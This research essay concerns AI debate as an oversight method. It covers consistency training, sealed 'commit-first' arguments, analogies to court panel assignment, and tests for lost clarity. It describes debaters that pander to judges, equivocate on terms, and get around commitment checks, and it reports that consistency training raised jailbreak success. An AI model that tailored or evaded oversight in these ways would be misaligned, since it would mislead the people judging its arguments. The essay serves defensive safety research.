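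For example, suppose half of a debater's speeches pander to the judge, and the highest-scoring speech of every four is chosen as a target. If pandering speeches always score higher, a target panders unless all four speeches are clean, so about 94% of targets pander (1 − (½)⁴). If pandering speeches always score lower, about 6% do. Choosing targets by their share of judges' votes is therefore risky, because speeches may win votes by pandering.

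In the experiments, scores usually had little connection with misalignment, and training on a single unselected response often worked about as well as selection. Africa and Mani think selection mattered less than how the training answers as a whole differed from what the model normally wrote. Sycophancy was an exception, staying almost level (−0.7 points) when models trained on one plain response per prompt but rising by 7.8 points when they trained on their own revised drafts.

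Whether BCT helps a debater depends on when the debater panders. If it panders only after reading a judge's outlook, the clean speech is sound and BCT should help. If the clean speech already caters to the judge it assumes by default, BCT will train the debater to give that speech to every judge. A test that only compared the speeches with each other would then find nothing wrong, because they would be consistent.

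Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned versions, which are the likelier starting point for a debater. But training to win could bring the problem back, so the safest time to collect clean speeches is probably before that training starts. Speeches collected later would need checking before use, for example to make sure they cover both the shops and the air.

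### From short answers to speeches against an opponent

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice answers, refusals and single replies. Political Consistency Training is the closest to a debate speech because it addresses emphasis and framing in written arguments. But Phan and colleagues tested only single exchanges and note that they could have missed bias that builds up over a conversation.

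Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested longer conversations in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They rejected a Gemma model's answers for up to 20 turns, which makes its replies sound increasingly distressed, and trained it to respond as calmly as it would without the rejections. On mathematical puzzles, BCT lowered the average distress score from 4.50 to 0.54 on a ten-point scale. ACT and two related methods made the distress worse, probably because they match activations on the prompt, while the distress develops in the replies. The same would apply to a debater that begins neutrally and starts tailoring its arguments in its rebuttal.

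Another of their experiments tested a situation similar to a debater inferring who the judge is from scattered hints. A model that reads enough harmless facts about a notorious person can start answering as that person. After BCT on about 200 examples involving one such figure, the model stopped taking on the identity of any of the 44 figures tested, including 43 that were not in its training examples. Training on one judge might therefore carry over to others. But no method worked reliably when the facts came after the question, so a trainer should vary where the judge's profile appears, at least when using BCT.

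Carry-over can also do harm. When Gautam and colleagues trained the model to stay calm under rejection, jailbreaks succeeded 87% of the time, up from 49%, apparently because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure. A debater trained to ignore a judge's outlook might likewise ignore the judge's questions.

The largest gap is that nothing in the training used in the BCT and ACT studies rewarded the model for following the cue, as the reward for beating an opponent in a debate can. Fine-tuning a debater for consistency once and then training it to win may therefore not be enough. Kenton and colleagues found that training with rewards could improve accuracy even in models whose prompts told them to misbehave, so rewards can override a model's initial behaviour and could override consistency too. It would be safer to keep the consistency term throughout debate training. The reward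 for winning has to stay as well, since Pres and colleagues warn that a model trained only to be consistent can find trivial solutions, such as giving the same empty speech every time.

Kenton and colleagues' training procedure is convenient for doing this over several turns. At each step, it picks a random turn, keeps everything before it fixed, and samples several continuations. A trainer could change the judge profile at that point and compare the continuations. This would isolate tailoring in the current turn but miss tailoring in earlier turns. Kenton and colleagues also used a single model for both debaters, so a consistency term would affect both sides at once.

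The direction of the results probably carries over to debate, but the effect sizes may not. BCT is the natural first step because it requires few resources and has worked in long conversations. A trainer could apply it before debate training and then use the on-policy method or the audience-invariance penalty while the debater learns to win. ACT looks like the weakest candidate because it does not act on the speech.

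| Method | Data needed | Access needed | What it holds constant | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on known answers | Claims with correct answers and made-up user opinions | Fine-tuning | The final answer | The smallest model learned to agree with false claims |
| BCT | Paired prompts and the model's own clean answers | Fine-tuning | The wording of the response | Copies faults in the clean answers |
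| ACT | Paired prompts that end the same way | Internal activations | How the model processes the shared ending | Made behaviour worse in long conversations |
| On-policy consistency training | Paired prompts | Token probabilities during training | How likely each token is with and without the cue | Fails if the teacher behaves badly on the clean prompt |
| Political Consistency Training | Topics, slanted sample answers and judge models | Reinforcement learning | Balance and substance | Inherits any slant in the sample answers |
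| Selecting the best of several responses | Several responses per prompt and a way to score them | Fine-tuning | Whatever the score favours | Spreads a fault that goes with high scores |

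## Fixing the arguments before the judge is assigned

The training methods above let the debater see who will judge it and try to teach it to ignore the judge's outlook. The commit-first rule keeps that information from the debater until its argument is fixed. It therefore works on a debater that nobody has trained to be invariant, including one from a company that gives the organisers no access to its training. The procedure has six steps:

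1. The organisers publish the question, assign the sides and fix the list of possible judges.
2. Each debater writes its argument without seeing the opponent's.
3. The organisers seal both arguments so that nobody can change them.
4. They draw a judge at random from the list.
5. They reveal the arguments to the judge and to both debaters.
6. Each debater makes a short reply, and the judge may ask questions before deciding.

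The organisers can seal an argument by publishing its hash, a short string of characters computed from the text. Changing even a comma would change the hash, so anyone can check later that the judge read what the debater submitted. If the judge is a model that asks no questions, leaving the judge profile out of the debaters' prompts has much the same effect. Sealing matters more when the debaters will learn something about the judge later, or when outsiders want proof that the arguments were written before the judge was assigned.

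The random draw of the judge also needs checking. Brown and Lee, in *Neutral Assignment of Judges at the Court of Appeals*, examined a judge's 1963 allegation that someone had skewed the panels of a US appeals court to secure majorities in favour of civil rights. They concluded that the allegation was probably true, and that most federal appeals courts still lacked adequate procedures to prevent a repeat. Debate organisers could take their random number from a public lottery held after the arguments are sealed, and publish a record of any judge they replace.

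A draw can treat some judges differently from others. In *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, Levy (2017) argues that courts can have valid reasons to depart from random assignment. Organisers who want an engineer to judge a debate about junction capacity, for example, could draw at random among the engineers.

### What the debaters commit to

The rule can fix a side, a list of claims and evidence, or a whole speech.

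| Commitment | What the debater can still fit to the judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A side | Claims, evidence, emphasis and wording | Leaves almost all tailoring possible |
| A list of claims and evidence | Emphasis and wording | A long list works as a menu |
| A full speech | Replies only | The judge may not understand it |

Committing to a side restricted the liar in Irving and colleagues' digit game, but it adds no restriction when the organisers assign the sides. A debater arguing for closure could still wait until the judge is drawn before deciding whether to talk about shops or air.

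A list is more useful. For the main street, the debater might commit to four claims, each with its evidence:

1. Seven cars in ten at rush hour are only passing through, and the ring road has room for them.
2. Deliveries end at ten in the morning, and the side streets have room for the later vans.
3. More people on foot will bring the shops more customers.
4. The air on the street will be cleaner.

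After the draw, the debater writes a speech from this list, using technical language for an engineer or plain language for a layperson. But it could have listed far more claims than it meant to use. If it can pick any two for its speech, a list of four gives it six possible pairs and a list of twelve gives it 66. The organisers should therefore limit the length of the list and require the speech to cover every claim on it. Even then, the debater could spend most of the speech on customers and mention the air only briefly.

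Committing to a full speech fixes the emphasis as well, but it prevents the debater from adjusting the speech for clarity. To recover some clarity, each debater can seal two versions, one technical and one plain, and the organisers can give the judge whichever suits their knowledge. Both versions exist before anyone knows who the judge is, so the organisers can check that they make the same case. A debater that expects engineers to favour cars could still slant the technical version, but the organisers might notice when they compare the two.

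### Keeping replies within the commitment

A strict ban on new claims would make replies nearly useless. If the opponent argues that the ring road is already full, the debater may need evidence it had no reason to submit earlier. A workable rule would let a reply either explain a committed claim or answer something the opponent said.

To enforce this, the organisers can give the reply to a separate model that has no stake in the result and does not see the judge profile. The model splits the reply into claims, matches each one to the committed claim it follows from or the opponent's claim it answers, and marks the rest as new. The organisers delete the new claims before the judge reads the reply.

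In the street debate, "vans that come after ten can unload round the corner" restates the second committed claim. A traffic count from the ring road is new evidence, but it is allowed because it answers the opponent. "Landlords will be able to charge higher rents" does neither, so it must be removed. "The florist will still get her flowers before she opens" is harder to classify because it may follow from the second claim. The checker would probably allow it, even if the debater chose the florist because this judge cares about traders.

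The checker will make mistakes, and organisers can estimate how often by testing it on a mix of replies with known additions and replies that only paraphrase the committed claims. Debaters could also abuse the exception for answering the opponent. For example, a debater might use a passing remark about business as an excuse to introduce a new argument about rents.

Finishing the replies before drawing the judge would be simpler. The organisers would show each debater the other's opening, collect and seal the replies, and only then draw the judge. The judge would read a complete debate written without any information about the judge, and only answers to the judge's own questions would need checking for tailoring.

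### Questioning an earlier copy of the debater

A debater can keep the wording it committed to but give it different meanings for different judges. Suppose it commits to the claim that shops will "keep their access to deliveries". It might tell a judge who values commerce that vans can still stop at the shop door, but tell a judge who cares about clean air that porters will bring goods from the side streets.

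Researchers at OpenAI met a similar problem in debate experiments published in 2020. People debated tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Dishonest debaters often evaded criticism by using a term in two senses and defending whichever sense their opponent wasn't attacking.

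In a simple case, the dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It argues that three primes lie between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. Each statement is true if "between" includes both ends, but together they count 5 twice.

To fix this, the researchers let a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has not seen the later exchange, so it cannot choose a definition to suit what was said there. If the copy says that the second range leaves out 5, that range contains only one prime and the second statement is false. If it says that both ranges include 5, the total is wrong. If copies give different answers, the questioner can show the judge the contradiction.

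In an idealised mathematical model of debate, this kind of questioning extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE, the class solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, to NEXP, which researchers believe is larger. The practical evidence is weaker. People can't be copied, so the human debaters had to replay the debate in good faith when an answer changed. The researchers found the method promising in several examples but reported no success rate. They also worried that it would make training unstable, because each debater gains by being predictable to its own copies and unpredictable to its opponent.

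Under the commit-first rule, the organisers can save a copy of an AI debater when it seals its arguments. After the judge is drawn, the opponent can question the copy, for example by asking whether "access" means that vans can stop at the shop door after ten. Because the copy was saved before the draw, it has to give a definition that would work for any judge. The copy could still answer evasively, and this method doesn't stop a debater from keeping its definitions the same while changing its emphasis.

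### When the judge misunderstands a committed argument

Suppose the debater has sealed only a technical speech: "Loading ends at 10:00. Later kerbside demand is 15% of the daily total, within the capacity of the side-street bays." The judge drawn is a layperson who values commercial freedom. She thinks the speech means the shops will lose 15% of their deliveries, but the vans making them would unload round the corner. She is about to vote against the closure because of this misunderstanding, and the opponent has no reason to correct her.

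The organisers could ban clarification. This is easy to enforce and stops the debater from tailoring anything to the assigned judge. It also gives debaters a reason to write plainly, since in training they would lose debates that judges misunderstood. But if most of the judges on the list are engineers, the debater may do better by writing for them, even if a few laypeople misunderstand. A layperson assigned to the debate would then decide the question on a mistake that one sentence could have cleared up.

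Alternatively, the debater could answer her questions using only its committed claims. If she asks whether the shops will lose deliveries, it could reply that the later vans can use the side-street bays. The checker would allow that answer but delete an added remark about freeing traders from regulation. However, the debater learns from her question what worries her. It can then choose a reassuring tone, or return to the point about customers while explaining the vans. A short word limit and a right of reply for the opponent would reduce this tailoring but not eliminate it.

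A separate model could explain the argument instead. It would receive the sealed speech and the judge's question, but not her profile, and its reward would not depend on who won. It would have no reason to mention customers when she asked about vans. It might still misread the speech, repair a weak argument, or try to please the judge, as the models in Carro and colleagues' experiment did when told what their judge was like. Debaters trained with the same explainer might also learn to write passages that it tends to present favourably. Both debaters should therefore see each explanation and be able to challenge it.

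The separate explainer seems best for questions about what a term or a number means. The debater probably has to answer questions about how its claims fit together, because an explainer would be guessing. The saved copy of the debater is a possible compromise because it knows the argument and has never seen the judge profile. However, it has still learned to win, and it may learn something about the judge from the question.

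### How US appeals courts name their judges

The closest institutional precedent comes from the thirteen US federal appeals courts, known as circuits, where a panel of three judges from a larger bench usually hears each case. Lawyers file written arguments, called briefs, and in some cases then answer the judges' questions at oral argument. A brief written before the court names the panel resembles a sealed speech. The Fourth Circuit's *FAQs* advise lawyers to develop all their major arguments in the briefs, because the court may decide any case without oral argument.

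The D.C. Circuit once reversed the commit-first order by naming the panel of judges when it scheduled oral argument, before the lawyers had filed their briefs. *Random Assignment of Judges at the Court of Appeals*, by law professor J. Robert Brown Jr. in The Race to the Bottom, quotes the explanation that Chief Judge Harry Edwards sent him in 1998. Edwards said the main reason was the parties' convenience. He added that some parties might settle to avoid certain judges, which would reduce the court's workload, though he thought they were wrong to believe that the panel predicted the result. The judges did not know whether more cases had settled.

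Revesz (2000), in *Litigation and Settlement in the Federal Appellate Courts*, showed that naming judges early creates incentives both to settle and to keep litigating. Jordan (2007), in *Early Panel Announcement, Settlement and Adjudication*, found some signs that the policy encouraged settlement, but called the effect "far from dramatic". Jordan studied settlement and the mix of cases that reached a decision, not the content of briefs. The study therefore doesn't show how much lawyers changed their arguments once they knew the judges, which is what matters for debate.

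In 2007, Jordan described early announcement as the D.C. Circuit's current practice, but the court had dropped it by March 2016. Its *Memorandum for Counsel*, revised that month, says the court will usually post the panel on its website 30 days before argument and will not disclose it earlier. The court's *Handbook of Practice and Internal Procedures* (2025) keeps the same rule. Brown found no official reason for the change. After it, no circuit named its judges before the briefs were in.

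The courts still differ on how much time they give lawyers to prepare for particular judges. *Prepping for the Panel (Or Not)*, a guide by the law firm Carlton Fields, lists ten circuits that announce the panel between about a week and a month before argument. The Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits give no advance notice. In the Fourth Circuit, lawyers learn who is on the panel on the morning of the argument, according to the court's *Oral Argument Calendar*.

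Frank Easterbrook, a judge on the Seventh Circuit, told the *National Law Journal* by email that his court's secrecy is meant to make lawyers prepare "to face the circuit as a whole" (quoted by Brown in the second part of *Random Assignment of Judges at the Court of Appeals*). He said many lawyers still address a judge's own past opinions, and the court has to remind them that an opinion represents the whole court. A lawyer who recognises a judge in the courtroom can also adapt on the spot, as a debater could in its replies.

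Steve Klepper (2013) wrote *Reflecting on Secrecy in 4th Circuit Panel Composition* on his way to argue before a panel whose judges the court had not yet named. A few months earlier, some lawyers had learned at 8:30 in the morning that the retired Supreme Court justice Sandra Day O'Connor would be on their panel. Klepper thought this secrecy probably led to broader arguments and made lawyers less likely to aim at two particular judges' votes. But he suspected that it favoured lawyers who appeared there often and could adjust quickly, and that it made anxious lawyers perform worse. He doubted that these effects changed many results, since briefs decide most appeals.

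Brown was more critical. He argued that surprise helps large firms that can research a judge in a few hours, and that lawyers would use most of a brief for general arguments even if they knew the panel. He also thought hiding the panel could keep judges from information they needed to decide consistently. His strongest objection was that secrecy hides changes to the panel. If a judge falls ill, someone could choose a replacement based on that person's views without the parties knowing. He proposed naming the panel before oral argument and disclosing any changes since the court first assigned the case.

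The objection about large firms mostly doesn't apply to AI debate, because two copies of the same model have equal resources. The objection about replacements still applies, but the organisers can answer it by publishing a record of the draw after the verdict. The point about useful information is harder to dismiss. A judge who has misunderstood a similar case before might benefit from an argument that addresses the mistake, but a sealed speech can do that only if the debater anticipates it.

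These courts provide a working example of the procedure and some informed opinion about its effects, but none of this work compares briefs written with and without knowledge of the panel. A debate experiment could easily make that comparison by having the same model write one speech before the judge is assigned and another after.

### How a debater can still adapt

Even when the judge is hidden, debaters can still know who the possible judges are. The D.C. Circuit has eleven authorised judgeships, enough for 165 different panels of three, even without the senior judges who also hear cases. A lawyer cannot write for each of those panels but can easily read up on eleven people. In an interview, Easterbrook (2013) recalled that as an advocate he would never have argued in an appeals court without first going to watch its judges, because their styles differ.

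Some judges in a pool matter more than others. Cal Blog of Appeal's *Does It Matter Who's on Your Panel* (2008) suggests finding out which judges write most of a court's opinions in a particular field and addressing their concerns in the brief. It also warns that many lawyers are too confident that they know a judge's biases.

Even without a description of the judge pool, a debater can learn over thousands of training debates what tends to win. It will then favour the argument that persuades the pool best on average, as a debater under a heavy penalty does. Sealing the speech before the judge is drawn doesn't prevent this, and if the same model judges every debate, the debater can still tailor its arguments to that model. The pool therefore needs judges with different outlooks in roughly equal numbers, which in practice may mean several different models or a varied group of people.

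A debater that knows the judge can also tailor its replies by repeating the claims that suit them and dropping the others. The checks on replies would miss this because the debater hasn't added a claim or changed a definition. Detecting it requires comparing what the debater emphasizes for different judges. Writing the replies before the judge is assigned prevents this unless the judge asks questions. The debater may learn as much about the judge from a question about vans or air quality as it would have from the profile.

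### Choosing between the rule and the penalty

The commitment rule is easier to enforce than a penalty because an outsider can verify compliance from the hashes and the record of the draw, without access to the debater's training or internal workings. A penalty's effectiveness depends on how well it measures difference. But the hashes prove only when the debater wrote its argument, not that the argument is fair to judges with different outlooks.

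A penalty requires several speeches for each training question but adds no work to debates after training. Commit-first requires only one speech, or two if the debater seals a plain version, but every debate also needs a pool of available judges, a draw to pick one and perhaps a checker. Commit-first also protects only the debates that use it. A debater trained under the rule has not practiced ignoring a judge profile, so it may start tailoring its arguments if someone later shows it one.

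Fixing the arguments in advance usually gives up more responsiveness than a penalty does. Under a well-designed penalty, a debater can still adjust its arguments for clarity and answer whatever the judge asks. With a sealed speech, it can do these things only to the extent that it prepared for them. That loss may be small for a single written verdict on a question such as the street closure, but it would be much larger in a long debate where the judge learns by asking questions.

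The two safeguards can also cover different parts of the debate. The organisers could seal the openings and train the debater with the penalty only on its replies. The openings need no penalty because the debater writes them without a judge profile. The trainer would then compare only short replies across judges, which would take less work than comparing whole debates, and the penalty would apply at the point where the debater first learns who it has to persuade.

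## Testing whether useful clarity has been lost

A debater can avoid an audience-invariance penalty by giving every judge the same speech, and this is the easiest way if the penalty counts every difference between speeches. That speech may leave laypeople misreading the figure for late deliveries if it is written for engineers, or give engineers nothing to check if it is written for laypeople, and a compromise could serve both groups badly.

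The reward for winning only partly protects against the loss of useful clarity. Suppose engineers and laypeople are equally common as judges, and the debater writes a different speech for each. The speech then reveals which kind of judge will hear it, which amounts to 0.69 nats of information. At a penalty weight of 0.1, writing two versions has to raise the win rate by about 7 percentage points to outweigh the penalty. A clearer speech that wins no extra votes brings the debater no extra reward, even if it helps the judge understand the question much better.

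The split objective, with separate penalties for outlook and knowledge, avoids this loss of clarity in principle. Training could still make the debater ignore more of the judge profile than the trainer intended. Nobody appears to have trained a debater this way, so the evidence on that risk comes from models that answer questions.

### Correct cues lose influence too

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin asked whether consistency training teaches a model which cues to ignore. Their main cue was a suggested answer, such as "I believe the answer is B", which can be right or wrong. They trained two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with BCT, ACT, rate matching and attention consistency training, which makes the model spread its attention over the question the same way with and without the cue. All four methods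 used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, and the cue always came before the question.

The researchers then took questions that a model got wrong without a cue both before and after training, and added a cue naming either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the cued answer before and after training.

| Method | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
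|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Attention consistency | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Rate matching | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they had predicted that every method would make models follow correct cues less, and they did so in every training run.

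This happens because each method trains the model to behave as it would without the cue, whether in its answers, activations or attention. A model can do this perfectly by ignoring the cue, whether or not the cue is right. The training data made this worse, because about 80% of the cues named a wrong answer and the uncued answers that BCT copies were often wrong too. For Gemma, those uncued answers contradicted 144 of the 239 correct cues.

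The simple audience-invariance penalty has the same property. It is zero for a debater that ignores the whole profile. As in the example with arguments A, B and C, it is as large for a plainer version of an argument as for a different appeal.

Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT more selective by using the answer key. They kept the model's answer as the training target if it was right, corrected it if it was wrong and the cue was right, and dropped the other questions. On Gemma, the rate of following correct cues fell by 24 percentage points, compared with 38 under ordinary BCT. But the rate of following wrong cues also fell by less, 23 points compared with 30, so the change mostly made the training weaker.

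### When the profile moves

The same researchers placed cues at four points in the prompt. The table shows how much of the models' tendency to follow wrong cues each method removed, with Gemma first and Llama second. A negative number means the trained model followed wrong cues more than the original did.

| Method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
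|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 95%, 72% | 89%, 46% | 40%, −15% | 18%, −21% |
| ACT | 92%, 93% | 79%, 70% | 13%, 10% | 9%, 7% |
| Attention consistency | 91%, 92% | 78%, 67% | 6%, 7% | 3%, 5% |
| Rate matching | 92%, 97% | 92%, 92% | 54%, 75% | 38%, 62% |

Most of ACT's effect disappeared when the cue came after the answer options. The greater strength of late cues doesn't explain the drop, because among cues of similar strength, ACT removed 82% of Llama's cue following when the cue came before the options and only 17% when it came after. Rate matching still worked well on Llama with late cues. On Gemma, part of its apparent effect came from the model's habit of answering D, which looks like resistance to cues for other letters. A stricter count put its effect on Gemma at 18% for cues just after the options and 10% for cues at the end.

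A debater trained with the judge profile at the top of the prompt might therefore ignore the judge's outlook there but tailor its speech when the same sentence comes after the question. It might also start tailoring when a judge reveals an outlook halfway through the debate. Correct cues also lost less influence when placed after the options, so a debater could fail to simplify for a layperson described at the top of the prompt but do it well for one described at the end. A clarity test that puts the description in only one position could miss this difference.

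Varying the cues' position during training helps, but it has drawbacks. When Gupta and colleagues spread the training cues over all four positions, BCT's effect at the end of the prompt rose from 18% to 93% on Gemma and from −21% to 55% on Llama. But its effect at the front fell by about half on Llama, and correct cues lost more influence on both models than under ordinary BCT.

The training also seems to have reduced the cue's effect without removing the mechanism behind it. Resetting a few attention heads, the parts of the model that carry the cue to the answer, corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors. The models were small and gave one-letter answers, so the exact figures are weak evidence about long speeches.

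### Resisting pressure and accepting corrections

Research on sycophancy shows a similar loss in models that learn to resist pressure from users. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked models a question. The user then either suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason or supplied a note with evidence for the right answer. A good model should change its answer only when given the evidence.

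The researchers trained four open models on four datasets by preference optimisation, which makes the better of two responses more likely. Training the models only to resist pressure made them give way less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In 9 of those 12, the models also became less likely to accept evidence, by at least one measure. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B gave way 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking dataset, but accepted a reference note 54 points less often. Training the models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations.

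Giving way and accepting evidence may be hard to separate because they share parts of the model. On one dataset, Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons most involved in each behaviour. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 neurons were on both lists. They then tried steering, which pushes a model's activations in a direction linked to a behaviour. Removing the overlap between the two directions before steering raised the number of successful settings from 5 to 10 out of 36, but the gains were small.

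*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found the same pattern in larger commercial models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake, so Claude Opus 5, which looked less sycophantic, also missed useful corrections. Prompts meant to reduce sycophancy lowered both kinds of adoption, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.90 for open models, on which the researchers also tried steering.

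They also set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two open models, using only examples of sycophancy to choose the weights. Llama 3.1 8B then changed its answer under user influence 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. A reliable source that named the correct answer also moved the model less than half as far as before, measured in log-odds. Scores on general tests hardly changed, so broad damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

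Earlier work had more success training for both goals. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models discuss trivia questions and preferred the replies that led to more correct answers later in the conversation. They trained models on examples of resisting persuasion, of accepting it, or of both. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B.

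| Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

An analysis of the 8B version suggests that the balanced training worked by getting the model to switch when it found the new answer more plausible than its own. The plausibility of the two answers predicted about 96% of its decisions. A debater has no such check on whether a city should close its main street, because people with different values may find the two sides equally plausible.

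Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, show why adjusting a single training weight may not be enough. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of resisting pressure and of accepting testimony, but no example depended on whether the witness was reliable. As they raised the weight on accepting testimony, the model's acceptance of a reliable witness rose from 0% to 97%, but its rejection of a witness no better than a coin toss fell from 85% to 0%. No weight gave good results on both. Before this training, the model accepted the reliable witness 67% of the time and rejected the other 52% of the time, so it at least partly distinguished the two.

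The remedy was to include reliability in the data. Each witness stated how often they were right, and the model was supposed to switch answers only if that figure exceeded its confidence in its own answer. Preference optimisation raised the rate of correct decisions from 64% to 84%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same target answers reached only 50%. The model still failed to apply the rule when reliability was expressed in phrases like "3 of 4" cases instead of percentages, and it relied on the witness's stated reliability instead of a separate audit.

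Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, tried a different remedy, reinforcement learning with cues that were right exactly half the time, so that following them gained the model nothing on average. Qwen3-4B's accuracy under wrong cues rose from 70.1% to 83.3%, and it kept its performance when the cue was right. Some of this improvement probably came from getting better at the questions themselves. On the validation questions, accuracy without any cue rose from 66.2% to 80.8%, while the accuracy gap between correct and wrong cues of the trained type grew from 8.0 points to 9.6. This remedy would be hard to copy in a debate, because a judge's outlook predicts which arguments win as long as that judge decides the result.

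### Accepting evidence and being understood

These experiments measure whether a model changes its answer when it should in response to what it's told, but not how clearly it writes. A debater could take account of every fact its opponent raises and still write in terms that a layperson can't follow, or it could write very plainly while ignoring a new traffic count.

The two losses may both come from training that weakens the response to part of a prompt without separating useful responses from harmful ones. A good debater should keep using information about what the judge knows, just as it should keep using a correct cue. But a correct cue contains an answer, while knowing that the judge is a layperson doesn't help decide whether to close the street. Choosing simpler words may also rely on different parts of the model. After Shapira and colleagues removed the 1,000 weights, the models could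 still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not become unresponsive to prompts in general. The results on cues and corrections are a reason to test for lost clarity, but they don't show that it has happened.

### A test for debaters

The test needs two debaters trained from the same starting point for the same number of steps, one with the penalty and one without. Comparing a debater with an earlier version of itself would mix the effect of the penalty with the effect of extra training. The trainer would then:

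1. Have each debater write speeches on the same questions for the four judge profiles, against the same opponent.
2. Recruit people who fit each profile, using a questionnaire on their priorities and a short test of traffic knowledge.
3. Assign each person at random to one debater's speeches.
4. Ask what the speech claimed, and only then ask for a verdict.

The comprehension questions should cover the points a judge needs, such as what happens to vans that arrive after ten, and any caveats, because a speech can seem clear by leaving them out. Engineers need some harder questions, such as ones about the assumptions behind the junction forecast, or they may score well from background knowledge alone. A few people should answer without reading any speech, to show how much readers could have guessed.

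A panel's verdicts set the standard for the judge's. The panel's members could spend a day studying the evidence from both sides and questioning independent experts, without seeing either debater's speeches. Each outlook needs its own panel, because a judge who values commerce may disagree with a panel that values clean air even if the judge understood the debate fully.

Some engineers should also read the speeches written for laypeople, and some laypeople should read those written for engineers. If laypeople understand the unpenalised debater's technical speeches as well as its plain ones, its clarity adjustments weren't helping, so the penalty can remove little clarity. Model judges would cost less, but the comprehension questions need human readers because a model told to act as a layperson can still interpret "kerbside demand".

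### Reading the results

The table shows invented averages over many questions, first without the penalty and then with it. The last column is the share of verdicts the debater won.

| Judge | Comprehension | Agreement with panel | Verdicts for the debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial freedom, engineer | 84% → 83% | 70% → 76% | 58% → 50% |
| Commercial freedom, layperson | 78% → 61% | 62% → 60% | 64% → 49% |
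| Environmental protection, engineer | 85% → 84% | 71% → 77% | 59% → 51% |
| Environmental protection, layperson | 79% → 62% | 63% → 61% | 65% → 50% |

The penalty worked as the trainer wanted for engineers, who understood the speeches as well as before and agreed with their panels more often. Laypeople understood much less than before, whatever their outlook, which suggests that the debater had started giving everyone the speech meant for engineers. Average agreement with the panel across all four groups still rose from 66.5% to 68.5%, so a trainer who looked only at the average would miss the problem.

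The fall in the debater's win rate is harder to interpret, because a debater that stops misleading judges should win less often. It helps to separate the questions where the panel sided with the debater from those where it didn't. If there are equally many of each, the debater's share of votes is its win rate plus the agreement rate minus 50% on the first kind, and its win rate minus the agreement rate plus 50% on the second.

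Among the commercially minded engineers, the debater's share of the vote fell from 78% to 76% when the panel agreed with it and from 38% to 24% when the panel did not, so nearly all the votes it lost were ones it should not have won. Among the commercially minded laypeople, its share fell from 76% to 59% when the panel agreed with it and from 52% to 39% when the panel did not, so it also lost many votes when it had the better case.

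If comprehension fell in every group, the debater might have become vague. If comprehension stayed the same but agreement with the panel fell, the debater might be explaining its claims well while leaving out something the judges needed.

Detecting differences this small requires large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting the engineers' rise from 70% to 76% at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about 850 independent verdicts from engineers per debater. Detecting the laypeople's fall from 62% to 60% would take over 9,000 per debater. The comprehension scores will probably yield a usable result first, because the losses there are larger and each reader answers several questions.

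### Remedies and what they let back in

Penalising differences in claims but not in wording gives the debater the most freedom to explain itself. It also lets the debater use loaded terms and shift its confidence again, unless the trainer checks for these separately. Dropped caveats are harder to catch, because the model that extracts the claims may treat a claim as the same with or without its caveat.

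Allowing the speech to depend only on the judge's knowledge is stricter, because loaded terms and emphasis must then also be the same for judges who differ only in outlook. But the debater could still use the judge's knowledge to guess their outlook and which weak assumptions they are unlikely to question. The penalty on main claims limits tailoring to either guess, but the debater could still present a weak assumption as background detail. The debater might also rely too much on the judge's profile, as Yang and Yeung's model relied too much on stated reliability, and keep giving simple explanations to a supposed layperson whose questions show expertise.

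How the trainer teaches this distinction may matter as much as the rule itself. Better targets did not make BCT selective, and supervised fine-tuning failed where preference optimisation worked. Both results suggest training the debater on comparisons between speeches rather than giving it speeches to copy. The comparisons would favour the plain version of a case for a layperson and the technical version for an engineer. For either judge, they would favour a speech that covers both the shops and the air over one that covers only what the judge cares about. No one appears to have tried this on speeches, and the failures of joint training in Ma and colleagues' experiments are a reason for caution.

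Fixing the argument first and explaining it afterwards protects the claims best, because the debater cannot change them once it knows who the judge is. The debater can still tailor the explanation, for instance through its choice of examples. A separate explainer that knows only the judge's level of knowledge has less opportunity to tailor.

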